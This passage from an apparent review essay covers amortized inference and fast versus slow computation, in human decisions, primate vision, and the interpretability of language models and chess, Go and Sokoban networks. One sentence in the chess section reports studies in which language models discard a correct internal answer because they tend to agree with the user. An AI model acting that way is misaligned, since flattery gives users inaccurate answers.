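*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (2024) tested the theory of policy compression on people. The study could distinguish models that penalized complex policies from models that did not, and the evidence supported several of the theory's main predictions. People's bias toward particular actions was related to how many situations they had to remember, but this result came from an older dataset not designed for the question. The study could not determine whether people's memory limit is fixed or adapts to the task.

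Earlier work found that people take longer to carry out more complex policies. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025) therefore predicts that shorter deadlines will lead people to use simpler policies, earn less and more often choose a "safety action" that does fairly well in every situation. But limited memory can't explain all repetition. In the 2024 study, most people's choices fell short of the best trade-off between reward and complexity, and the researchers suggest that motor habits or a tendency to repeat the previous action may also play a part.

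## Evidence from neural recordings and models of perception

An animal's choices show what it has learned, but not which steps its brain took to reach them or how long each step lasted. Neural recordings can show some of this, and researchers have used them to look for fast, learned guesses in vision.

### A fast sweep and a slower phase

Neuroscientists often divide visual recognition into two phases. In the first, called the feedforward sweep, signals pass from the eyes through a series of brain areas in about 150 milliseconds. This sweep is enough to recognize many objects and get the gist of a scene. In the second, slower phase, called recurrent processing, signals also travel within each area and back to earlier ones, which adds context and helps with ambiguous images.

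Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid predictive coding*, propose that the feedforward sweep makes a first guess by amortized inference, which recurrent processing then refines for the particular image. Recognition is fast. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024), in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, review experiments in which people understood images shown for 50 milliseconds or less, even when another image followed immediately. But speed alone does not rule out recurrent processing, because feedback from one visual area to the area below it can take as little as 10 milliseconds, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*. Some feedback could therefore occur within the first 150 milliseconds.

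### How hybrid predictive coding works

In predictive coding, each layer of a network predicts the activity of the layer below it, and the lowest layer predicts the image. The network adjusts its activity to minimize the prediction errors. The quantity it minimizes, called free energy, is the ELBO with its sign reversed, so predictive coding is a form of variational inference.

A network with one input $x$ and one hidden quantity $\mu$ shows the steps. Suppose the top-down connection predicts an input of $2\mu$, and the prior favors values of $\mu$ near 3. If both errors count equally, the network minimizes:

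$$F=\tfrac12(x-2\mu)^2+\tfrac12(\mu-3)^2$$

For an input of 10, the best value of $\mu$ is 4.6, a compromise between the 5 that the input suggests and the 3 that the prior favors. Hybrid predictive coding adds a feedforward connection that guesses $\mu$ directly from the input:

1. **Guess.** The feedforward connection multiplies the input by a learned weight. If the weight is 0.40, the guess is 4.0.
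2. **Compare.** The top-down connection uses this guess to predict an input of 8, which is 2 too low. The guess is also 1 above the value the prior favors.
3. **Refine.** The network moves $\mu$ in small steps that reduce $F$. With a step size of 0.1, $\mu$ goes to 4.3, 4.45 and 4.53, approaching 4.6.
4. **Learn.** The network changes the feedforward weight to bring the next guess closer to 4.6, and changes the top-down weight to reduce the remaining prediction error.

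The slow phase produces the answers that train the fast phase. If we hold the top-down weight fixed for simplicity, a feedforward weight of 0.46 would give the right answer for this input without refinement. For an input of 20, the same weight would give 9.2 instead of the correct 8.6, so a less familiar input would still need some refinement.

Tschantz and colleagues tested a larger version of the hybrid network on handwritten digits, supplying the correct labels during training. With 100 refinement steps per image, it classified digits about as well as ordinary predictive coding, which has no feedforward guess. With only ten steps, the hybrid network did almost as well as it had with 100, while the ordinary network failed to classify the digits at all. When the hybrid network could stop once its prediction errors were small enough, the number of steps on familiar digits fell to zero.

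The slow phase also made learning more efficient. After training on only 100 images, the full network still performed well, but its feedforward guesses were poor.

In another test, the researchers trained the network on roughly half of the digits and then switched to the other half. The number of refinement steps rose sharply, as expected if the feedforward connections had not learned the new digits. But just after the switch, the network settled on an answer in several steps and still could not classify the new digits. Its top-down model had not learned those digits either, so small prediction errors did not mean the answer was right.

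### Images that take the brain longer

If the brain refines a fast guess, difficult images should take longer to recognize even when signals from them arrive without delay. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) tested this in macaques in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*. They showed two monkeys 1,320 images for 100 milliseconds each and had them choose which of two objects they had seen. They then compared the monkeys' accuracy on each image with that of AlexNet, an image-recognition network with only feedforward connections. They identified 266 "challenge" images, on which the monkeys did much better than AlexNet, and 149 "control" images, on which both did about equally well.

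They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. For every 10-millisecond interval, they trained simple classifiers to identify the object from the neural activity. They counted an image as solved when the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys. The median solution time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

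Neurons began responding to both kinds of image at almost the same time, so the 30-millisecond delay was not due to signals arriving late. The delay was still about 24 milliseconds when the researchers equalized basic properties such as contrast, and 28 when the monkeys looked at the images without choosing. Kar and colleagues estimate that signals take 10 to 15 milliseconds to pass from one stage to the next, so the delay leaves time for at least two more stages of processing.

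They also tried to interrupt the later processing by showing a scrambled image immediately after each picture. Earlier research suggests that this disrupts recurrent signals while leaving the feedforward sweep mostly intact. When pictures were shown for 100 milliseconds or less, the scrambled image reduced accuracy more for challenge images than for control images. At 267 milliseconds the difference disappeared, presumably because the monkeys had time to finish processing both kinds.

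These results are good evidence that some images need extra processing, but the evidence that recurrence provides it is indirect, because the researchers did not switch off any recurrent circuit. The results are weaker evidence that the extra processing refines an amortized guess. AlexNet's activity predicted 44% of the explainable variation in early neural responses but less than 20% in later ones. Deeper feedforward networks predicted the late responses better, as did a network with recurrent connections. The brain could therefore be using recurrence to apply more learned transformations, without checking a guess against a model of how images arise.

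The change in neural activity over time also doesn't fit the simplest version of the hybrid theory. In the simulated network, the same output units hold both the first guess and the refined answer, but in the monkeys, classifiers trained on early activity did not work on late activity. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* also reports that neurons in this region change how they represent images. On the other hand, *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream are consistent with hierarchical error signals* reports activity consistent with error signals passing between levels, which predictive coding needs.

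If slow processing trains the fast sweep, the delay should shrink with practice. Kar and colleagues did not set out to test this, but their data show little sign of it. With images and numbers of recording sites matched, the delay was about 30 milliseconds in the trained monkeys and 34 in two monkeys that had never learned the task. The researchers chose the challenge images because AlexNet failed on them, not because monkeys rarely see such things, so the experiment doesn't show whether the brain's fast answers are worse for rare queries, as a limited recognition model's would be.

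### A network that runs a face-drawing program backwards

In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020) asked what the brain's fast mapping might compute. They started with a graphics program that draws a face from 404 numbers describing its three-dimensional shape, surface coloring, lighting and viewing angle. They drew 200,000 random faces with it, then trained a network to recover the numbers from each picture.

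This is amortized inference with a known generative model (a model of how causes produce observations). In one pass, the network found descriptions that matched the pictures better on average than those a Monte Carlo search found after hundreds of steps.

The researchers compared this network with earlier recordings from three macaques viewing 175 photographs of 25 people in seven poses. The recordings came from three stages of the brain's face-processing system. Neurons at the earliest stage respond mainly to the pose of the head. Those at the middle stage respond similarly to mirror-image poses, such as left and right profiles, and those at the last stage respond to a person's identity from almost any angle.

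For each stage, Yildirim and colleagues measured how similar the neural responses were for every pair of photographs. They used these similarities to score how strongly each stage reflected pose, mirror symmetry and identity, and did the same for three layers of the network. The network's scores correlated with the brain's at 0.96, compared with 0.36 for a network trained only to identify people.

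The 0.96 summarizes only nine scores, three for each stage, so it is less impressive than it sounds. It doesn't mean the network predicted 96% of what the neurons did. The neural data also came from 150 to 250 milliseconds after each photograph appeared, by which time recurrent processing could have changed the responses. The match supports the idea that the brain works out the causes of an image, but does not show that it does so in a single sweep.

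Other studies disagree about which networks produce these response patterns. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports the middle stage's mirror symmetry in convolutional networks, a common type of image network, so this feature may not require training on a face-drawing program. But *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas* finds, as its title indicates, that these networks do not explain the middle stages' tuning.

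The face-drawing network also predicted some human mistakes. When people look at a hollow mask lit from above, they tend to see a normal face lit from below. The network made the same error about the light, although Yildirim and colleagues had not trained it on hollow faces. The error may come from a learned mapping failing on a rare input, but exact Bayesian inference could also produce it, because normal faces are much more common than hollow ones and the shading fits both. The illusion therefore does not show that the brain uses a shortcut.

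### Training fast responses during rest

Hybrid predictive coding trains its fast guess while processing images, but a brain could also do some of this training offline. In replay, neurons that fired in sequence during an experience fire again in a similar order during rest or sleep. The best-known examples come from rats, whose hippocampus can replay a route through a maze after the run.

Replay in the brain may update cached values without new experience, as in the Dyna method described earlier. Suppose a rat has a cached value of 0.80 for pressing a lever that delivers food, then learns that the food is no longer worth eating. If its brain replays the press five times with a reward of zero and a learning rate of 0.4, the value falls to about 0.06 without the rat touching the lever.

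To correct a cached value, replay would have to combine the old action with the food's new value. Replaying the original rewarded experience would keep the outdated value high. Overtrained rats often keep pressing the lever after the food loses its value, so replay evidently does not always correct cached values in time.

Yildirim and colleagues suggest something similar for perception. Their network learned from computer-generated faces, and they propose that generative models in the brain could supply training examples. Peters and colleagues describe a related finding that spontaneous activity in the visual cortex, which occurs without visual input, resembles the activity that images produce. The resemblance grows after young animals first open their eyes.

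The brain could be generating samples from what it has learned about the world, but random noise passing through learned connections might produce similar patterns. Either explanation could be true without the activity training anything. A stronger test would be to interrupt replay after learning and check whether fast responses to the practiced problems improve less than they do when replay is left intact.

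### Which algorithm the brain uses

Peters and colleagues brought together 13 researchers with opposing views of vision, including DiCarlo, who worked with Kar on the monkey experiment, and Yildirim and Tenenbaum, who worked on the face network. They contrast discriminative computation, which maps an image directly to an answer, with generative computation, which uses a model of how the world produces images. They conclude that the primate brain uses an unknown algorithm that may combine the strengths of both.

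One possibility is that the brain makes an amortized guess, then refines it through generative inference when it has enough time and energy. Another is that the work is divided between levels, with fast discriminative processing summarizing an image before generative inference begins. The two kinds of computation could also be blended more thoroughly, with no clear boundary between them.

Existing evidence does not settle whether the brain recognizes objects with a generative or a discriminative model, because both kinds of model can explain many of the same findings. Many generative algorithms need feedback connections, but these connections could also direct attention or carry learning signals. Longer reaction times to difficult images could come from generative refinement, a recurrent discriminative network, or a feedforward network whose signals build up gradually. People can imagine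 objects that are not there, so the brain can generate images, but it may not use this ability to recognize objects.

Some results favor combining discriminative and generative models. People can often recognize an object under a cloth, even though they can't see any of its surface. In one study that Peters and colleagues describe, a hybrid model matched people's judgments of such objects better than a purely discriminative or purely generative model.

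To tell the accounts apart, they propose testing all three kinds of model on the same tasks, including images unlike those in training. They also suggest building artificial networks of known types and checking whether researchers can identify each network's type from recordings of its activity. If the methods fail on these networks, they can't be trusted to identify the brain's algorithm.

### Seeing what one knows is false

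Vision sometimes conflicts with a person's beliefs. Peters and colleagues point out that people who know two squares in an illusion are the same color still see them as different. When one object hides part of another, people may see the hidden part as completing a simple symmetrical shape, even if they saw the whole object earlier and know it has a different shape.

These conflicts could come from a fast mapping that ignores other knowledge, or from a generative model confined to the visual system that has no access to what the person knows. The conflicts show that different parts of the mind can give incompatible answers, but not that either answer came from a cache.

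An effect called conditioned perception is closer to caching. Koblinger and colleagues cite evidence that people's first judgment about what they see biases their later estimate of the same quantity. For instance, someone who has judged that dots are drifting to the right of a line may then overestimate how far to the right they are going. The bias would arise if people treated their first judgment as a fact, but this evidence is behavioral and does not identify the neural process.

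Researchers could connect the recordings to context-bound inconsistency by training animals to expect different things in two settings, then showing them the same ambiguous image in both, with the setting irrelevant to the right answer. If early neural activity corresponded to different answers in the two settings and later activity to the same answer, that would be direct evidence of an amortized guess and its correction. The experiment would still concern beliefs about an image, not goals.

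## Evidence of shortcuts and search inside trained networks

Researchers can read any internal value in an artificial network, change it and rerun the same input, whereas Kar and colleagues did not switch off any of the brain circuits they studied in monkeys. Researchers have used this access to find out what trained networks compute in a single pass. A network could apply many stored shortcuts, run a general procedure that works on any input, or look ahead through possible actions before choosing one.

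### Arithmetic from many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that four openly available language models neither memorized the answers nor calculated digit by digit when they correctly completed problems such as "226 − 68 =" without written working. They mainly studied the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.

The researchers first located the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with its output for an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, copied the numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt. Feedforward layers in the second half of the network, which process each position separately, then produced the answer. About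 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough for the model to answer correctly.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, and many directly raise the scores of answers that fit it. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to such patterns.

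A simplified version of the calculation shows how such rules combine. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, and another does the same for every answer from 140 to 165. A third adds a point to every answer ending in 8, because the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8.

| Answer | 150 to 180 | 140 to 165 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
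| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The correct answer, 158, wins even though no single rule picks it out. Without the first rule, 148 and 158 would tie.

Nikankin and colleagues removed rules from the real network in the same way. When they switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on sums the rule covered, and by less on other sums. The model could still do many of the covered sums because several kinds of rule contribute to each one. The researchers then predicted which neurons each sum would need and switched off only those. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. The second test is stronger evidence because it shows that the rules identify the neurons behind an individual answer.

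Rules like these could amount to a general method if they always worked, because rules for an answer's last digit and its approximate size would together determine every answer. But some neurons fail to respond to sums that fit their pattern. Sums the model got wrong fit the patterns of more neurons, on average, than sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

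The finding may not apply to every model. Llama 3 reads any number up to 1,000 as a single unit, and the researchers caution that models reading one digit at a time might work differently.

### Shortcuts through a step-by-step task

Some tasks seem to need one step for every input. Suppose someone receives 100 instructions, each to either flip a light switch or leave it alone, and has to say whether the light is on at the end. A step-by-step machine would update its record of the switch 100 times. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the number of inputs.

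Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can exactly simulate any machine with a finite number of states, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. One way is to combine instructions before applying them. If the instructions are "flip" and "leave", for example, "flip, flip" has the same effect as "leave", and "flip, leave" has the same effect as "flip". Combining neighboring pairs reduces 100 instructions to one in seven rounds (50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2, 1).

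Many machines have even shorter shortcuts, which use the same number of layers for sequences of any length. For the light switch, a single layer can count the flips and check whether the count is odd. But a machine that tracks the order of five objects as someone shuffles them has no such shortcut, unless two classes of circuits that theorists conjecture to be different turn out to be the same.

The proofs show that these shortcuts exist, but not that training will find them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers to imitate 19 machines on random sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind.

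The learned shortcuts failed when the inputs changed. In training, half the instructions for the light switch were flips, so fewer than one sequence in a billion would have contained 80 flips or more. When the researchers made flips more or less common, accuracy fell, and the errors depended on the number of flips in a sequence. One would expect this pattern if the network counts flips but has learned which counts are odd only for those that appeared in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences.

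A recurrent network, which updates one state at a time, kept perfect accuracy in both tests, and so did a transformer trained to write down each intermediate state. Counting flips is therefore a sound method, but training covered too few counts for the network to learn it fully. As in the drilling example, high accuracy on familiar inputs did not reveal the problem.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

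A network can also amortize learning, as does the earlier network that predicts flips of coins drawn from a mix of fair and biased ones. Each training sequence comes from a new coin, so good predictions depend on inferring the type of coin from the flips. If training scores the log probability assigned to each actual result, the exact Bayesian prediction has the best expected score. A well-trained network would therefore give heads a probability of 0.50 before any flips, 0.56 after one head and 0.89 after ten in a row. Its parameters don't change as it processes the flips, so training has produced a fast mapping from examples to updated predictions. Researchers call this in-context learning. The prior-data fitted networks described earlier do the same with whole datasets.

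This can go wrong even if the network performs the calculation perfectly. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a type that was never in the training mix. After 100 flips with 70 heads, exact updating favors "fair" over "biased toward heads" by about 10,000 to 1, so the network predicts heads with a probability of 0.50. More flips of this coin would only increase those odds. A network that predicted 0.70 would be more accurate, even though it would depart from Bayes' rule for its training mix.

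The calculation itself can also be wrong. Young's neural processes changed their uncertainty in response to measured values that should not have affected it, and networks that Hülskamp and colleagues trained separately gave conflicting results on real datasets. Unfamiliar counts could cause errors here too, although a small miscount matters less when predicting a coin flip than when tracking a light switch. Counting 80 heads as 79 barely changes the posterior, but if 80 switch flips are counted as 79, the answer about the light is reversed.

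### When a familiar association beats the prompt

Language models also have to infer what kind of answer a prompt calls for. Xie and colleagues (2022) proposed that models do this by something like Bayesian inference over hidden tasks. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) builds on that proposal to explain why models sometimes ignore decisive information.

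One of their examples is a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. As in the drilling example, the right answer combines a prior, here from training, with evidence from the prompt.

Suppose training gives a model prior odds of 50 to 1 in favor of walking short distances, and the mention of a car wash should count as 1,000 to 1 evidence for driving. Exact updating would then favor driving by 20 to 1. If the model instead counted the car wash as only 10 to 1 evidence, it would favor walking by 5 to 1.

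The study's main theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the odds between the two candidates, and a more general version assumes that it can change them only by a limited factor. The theorems therefore describe what happens if a model gives the prompt too little weight. Only the experiments can show whether models actually do so.

In the larger experiment, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Models had to pick the right scientist without the internet. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately, to see whether the models knew them. The table gives error rates for each model at its lower reasoning setting.

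| Model | Only names supplied | Names only, both facts known | Full profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |

When DeepSeek's model had given both facts correctly if asked directly, it still contradicted them on about a third of the comparison questions. Guessing would be wrong on half. Gemini's low error rate warrants caution because the researchers used Gemini to help write the questions. More reasoning reduced errors in the other three models but not in Gemini.

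A second test used 500 everyday choices, like the car wash, in which the prompt contained the decisive information. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

These results are good evidence that models can fail to use what they know or have just read. They are weaker evidence that frequent associations in training are the cause, because the researchers had no access to the training data and could not measure how often those associations occurred. A simple preference for famous names does not explain the errors, since every model setting made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers suggest that narrower associations, such as one between a person and an award, may override the decisive fact.

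### Game programs with and without search

Board games let researchers measure a network's cached judgment separately from deliberation. A program can play the move its network rates highest, or use the same network to guide a search through possible continuations. This search is direct optimization because the program looks for the best-scoring move at the moment of choice.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compares the Elo ratings of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, with and without search. A 200-point lead in Elo means winning about 75% of games. The network alone was rated 3,055, while the full program, searching for five seconds per move, was rated 5,185. If the scale held over such a large gap, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network alone was still a strong player,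 rated close to the earlier version of AlphaGo that had used search to beat the European champion.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches, in a loop:

1. **Guess.** For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move, $p$, and an estimate of who will win, $v$.
2. **Search.** The program explores continuations, 1,600 times per move in the first training run. It favors moves that have scored well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. The network evaluates each new position that the search reaches.
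3. **Play.** The share of visits to each move gives improved probabilities, $\pi$. The program uses them to choose its move and plays the game to the end, which gives the actual result, $z$.
4. **Learn.** Training changes the network so that $p$ moves closer to $\pi$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$.
5. **Repeat.** The improved network guides the next round of searches.

Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, training minimizes:

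$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 30%, but the search finds a strong reply to A and visits A 160 times and B 1,440 times. The search probabilities are therefore 10% and 90%. The second term of the error is 1.12 for the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.33 if the network matched the search exactly. After many such corrections, the network can identify in one pass the kind of move that once took 1,600 simulations to find.

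This is amortized inference trained on the results of a slow calculation, as in Dyna and hybrid predictive coding. The network may never catch up with the search, because improving the network also improves the search. The ratings above come from a version trained on 29 million games over about 40 days.

### How much search a larger network can absorb

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to put as much of a chess engine's search as possible into a network. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. They then trained transformers on the resulting 15.3 billion evaluations to predict a move's chance of winning. To play, the network evaluates every legal move, typically about 30, and picks the best without examining the opponent's replies.

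Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the chess website Lichess. The researchers also ran a tournament between programs, with ratings on a different scale.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles without search | Puzzles with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
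| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Searchless transformer | 2,299 | – | 95.4% | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | – | 2,711 | – | 99.8% |

For AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, the figures without search come from the part of the network that proposes moves. Comparisons between rows are rough, because the programs were trained differently and not all received the earlier moves of the game as input. Within a row, search added 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela.

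Very few of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the transformer was not just recalling answers. But it was still 412 points behind the engine it had learned from. Increasing its size from 9 million to 136 million parameters gained 234 points, and doubling it from there gained another 40. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether further growth would close the gap.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves the checkmate takes, but the researchers recorded all these cases as a 100% chance of winning. The network therefore rated several winning plans about equally and could switch between them without completing any, so a game could end in a draw even though each move was rated highly. The researchers added a rule that had Stockfish choose among the top moves in these positions. Training on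 the number of moves to checkmate, which the training answers left out, might also have helped.

### Looking ahead within a single pass

A network without external search could still be searching internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's network with its search turned off. They chose about 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network sees the checkmate coming, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers tested this in three ways:

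- **Replacing information.** They replaced the network's internal values for one square with values from a slightly altered board. In a middle layer, doing this to the square of the player's next move, such as h4, lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to take it from 50% to 13%. The most important of the unrelated squares averaged only 0.55.
- **Cutting a connection.** One attention head often carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single number to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
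- **Reading out the move.** A simple classifier could identify the player's next move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. On an untrained network, the same method reached 15%.

The first two tests are more convincing because they show that the network uses the information it contains. However, Jenner and colleagues looked only at positions likely to need look-ahead, and at only one line of play in each, whereas full search would compare several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers alternative sequences and can process information up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

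Researchers have found plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports an internal plan that influences a network's actions and predicts them about 50 steps ahead. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps. The network sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and training rewards this behavior.

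*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces such plans to parts of the network that represent moving in a particular direction, either soon or later on. It also reports that giving the network extra thinking time, by having it process the first screen ten times before moving, raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports evidence suggesting that the planning involves search. Some apparent mistakes in the plans may come from the network trying out variations.

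These Sokoban networks learned to plan through model-free reinforcement learning, a training method that involves no planning and that psychologists associate with cached values.

### Heuristics and look-ahead in the same network

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead can reach the right move without the network choosing it. They identified the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In some puzzles, a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

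Because checking 15 layers gives many chances to find the right move by luck, the researchers repeated the three tests of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. They got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. The network also had a separate output that estimated who would win. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output conflicted with the network's choice of move, rating the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen one.

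Most forgotten solutions involved giving up a piece, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. The last layers generally favored safer play. When the researchers altered a late layer to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their view that a learned preference for safety overrides the winning move. But the altered network also solved some puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than undo the override.

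Training did not directly teach this mistake. Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training answers, and it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. These positions had probably never come up in training, where safe moves usually work. The full program also found the correct moves when given enough search, although the network's final layer made it take longer. The same layer helped on puzzles the network already solved.

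Similar conflicts occur in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which the correct answer could be read from a middle layer, but later layers replaced it after the prompt gave false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user.

One checkmate puzzle shows how look-ahead and heuristics combine. The network's final output gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%. Cutting the connection that carries information back from the later move lowered the probability to 1.0%. The connection therefore added about 1.8 to the move's log-odds, but the move needed another 2.8 to reach 50%.

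Heuristics and search both contribute to the network's score for each move, even within a single pass, and their relative influence varies with the position. Adding an external search doesn't separate them, because that search uses the network's quick evaluations to choose which moves to explore, and those evaluations may already include some look-ahead.

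## Experiments that give language models more time to reason

A Go program can rely on its search because the rules determine what each move leads to. The closest equivalent for a language model is test-time reasoning, which usually means writing out steps before the answer, but no fixed rules guarantee that those steps are right. In 2026, several groups measured how much this reasoning improves answers compared with responding directly.

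### Counting letters one at a time

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) gave seven language models a task that needs only a running count. Each model saw one letter per turn of a conversation, and after the last letter it had to say which of two letters had appeared more often. A standard sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one and 18 of the other. The researchers fixed the model's reply to "WAIT" after every letter but the last, so that it always received the whole sequence. The model then answered once directly and once after reasoning.

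To find out how much each letter affected the answer, they estimated an integration kernel, which is a list of weights, one for each position in the sequence. Let $x_i$ be +1 if letter $i$ is an A and −1 if it is a B, and let $y$ be the model's log-odds for answering A. The kernel is the set of weights $w_i$ that best predicts $y$ over many sequences:

$$y\approx b+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

The constant $b$ represents any fixed preference for one answer. Correct counting gives every position the same weight. Suppose the weights for five letters are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, and $b$ is zero. For the sequence A, A, A, B, B the log-odds are −0.9, so the model gives the right answer, A, a probability of only 29%. For B, B, A, A, A the log-odds are +1.1, and the probability of A is 75%. Only the order has changed, so the difference in probability is context-bound inconsistency.

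When the models answered directly, their kernels had roughly this shape, with a small peak at the start, little weight in the middle and a lot at the end. When they reasoned first, the weights were nearly uniform, and the models gave the correct answer a higher probability at every sequence length.

Without reasoning, the models scored about as badly as guessing. The score was the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so always saying 50% scores 0.69. The models may still have been right more than half the time, because overconfidence makes the score worse. For example, a model that is always 90% sure and right 60% of the time scores 0.98, which is worse than guessing.

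Reasoning could help a model count letters by producing a count it lacked, or by helping it use a count it already had. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues inspected, models went back over the letters, wrote down running totals, and drew on those totals for the final answer. This favors the idea that reasoning produces the count. But the researchers picked these examples as illustrations. They didn't alter the written totals to see whether the answer changed, or check whether the model's internal state already held a count.

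The amount of reasoning rose steeply with the number of letters and much less with how close the two counts were. The model also has to repeat the reasoning for each new sequence, as in memoryless inference. Yet networks can amortize counting. Xue and colleagues cite a study of a commercial language model that keeps an internal count of characters to predict where a line will break. The difference may come from the query distribution, since line breaks are very common in text and tallies of two letters across 40 turns of conversation are presumably rare.

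Xue and colleagues also tested models with feedback. The models played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, without reasoning, and were told after each game only whether they had been right. Over the ten games, they gave the correct answer less probability, their choices became less random, and the last letter influenced those choices more. This is weak evidence about learning, because the models' parameters never changed and the conversation kept growing. The share of attention on the current game's letters fell from 4.5% to 3.8%, so the conversation's length alone might explain the lower probability of correct answers. The largest of the seven models uses 12 billion parameters at a time, and the researchers did not test frontier models.

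### Biases that reasoning did not reduce

Unlike counting, many everyday decisions have no right answer or obvious method. Psychologists often attribute people's errors in these decisions to fast, intuitive judgment. If written reasoning works like human deliberation, it should reduce the same errors in language models. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* with 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases, and 12,350 calls to seven models.

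Each scenario had a plain version and one with a supposedly irrelevant change, such as an arbitrary number placed before a request for an estimate. The model answered each version ten times by choosing a number on a scale. The bias score is the shift in its average answer divided by the length of the scale, and it is positive if people tend to shift in the same direction. On a scale from 1 to 11, a shift from 5.0 to 6.6 scores 0.16 if people also tend to shift upward.

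| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move estimates toward a number they have just seen | +0.163 | 0.037 |
| Framing | Choose differently when a gain is reworded as a loss avoided | −0.336 | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.586 | 0.256 |
| Confirmation | Favor evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | 0.227 |
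| Escalation of commitment | Put more into a failing project because they have already invested | −0.070 | 0.197 |
| Availability | Judge events by how easily examples come to mind | −0.035 | 0.256 |

Only anchoring had an effect in the same direction as in humans. The effects of framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation were in the opposite direction in all seven models, but with five scenarios each, only the framing result was statistically reliable.

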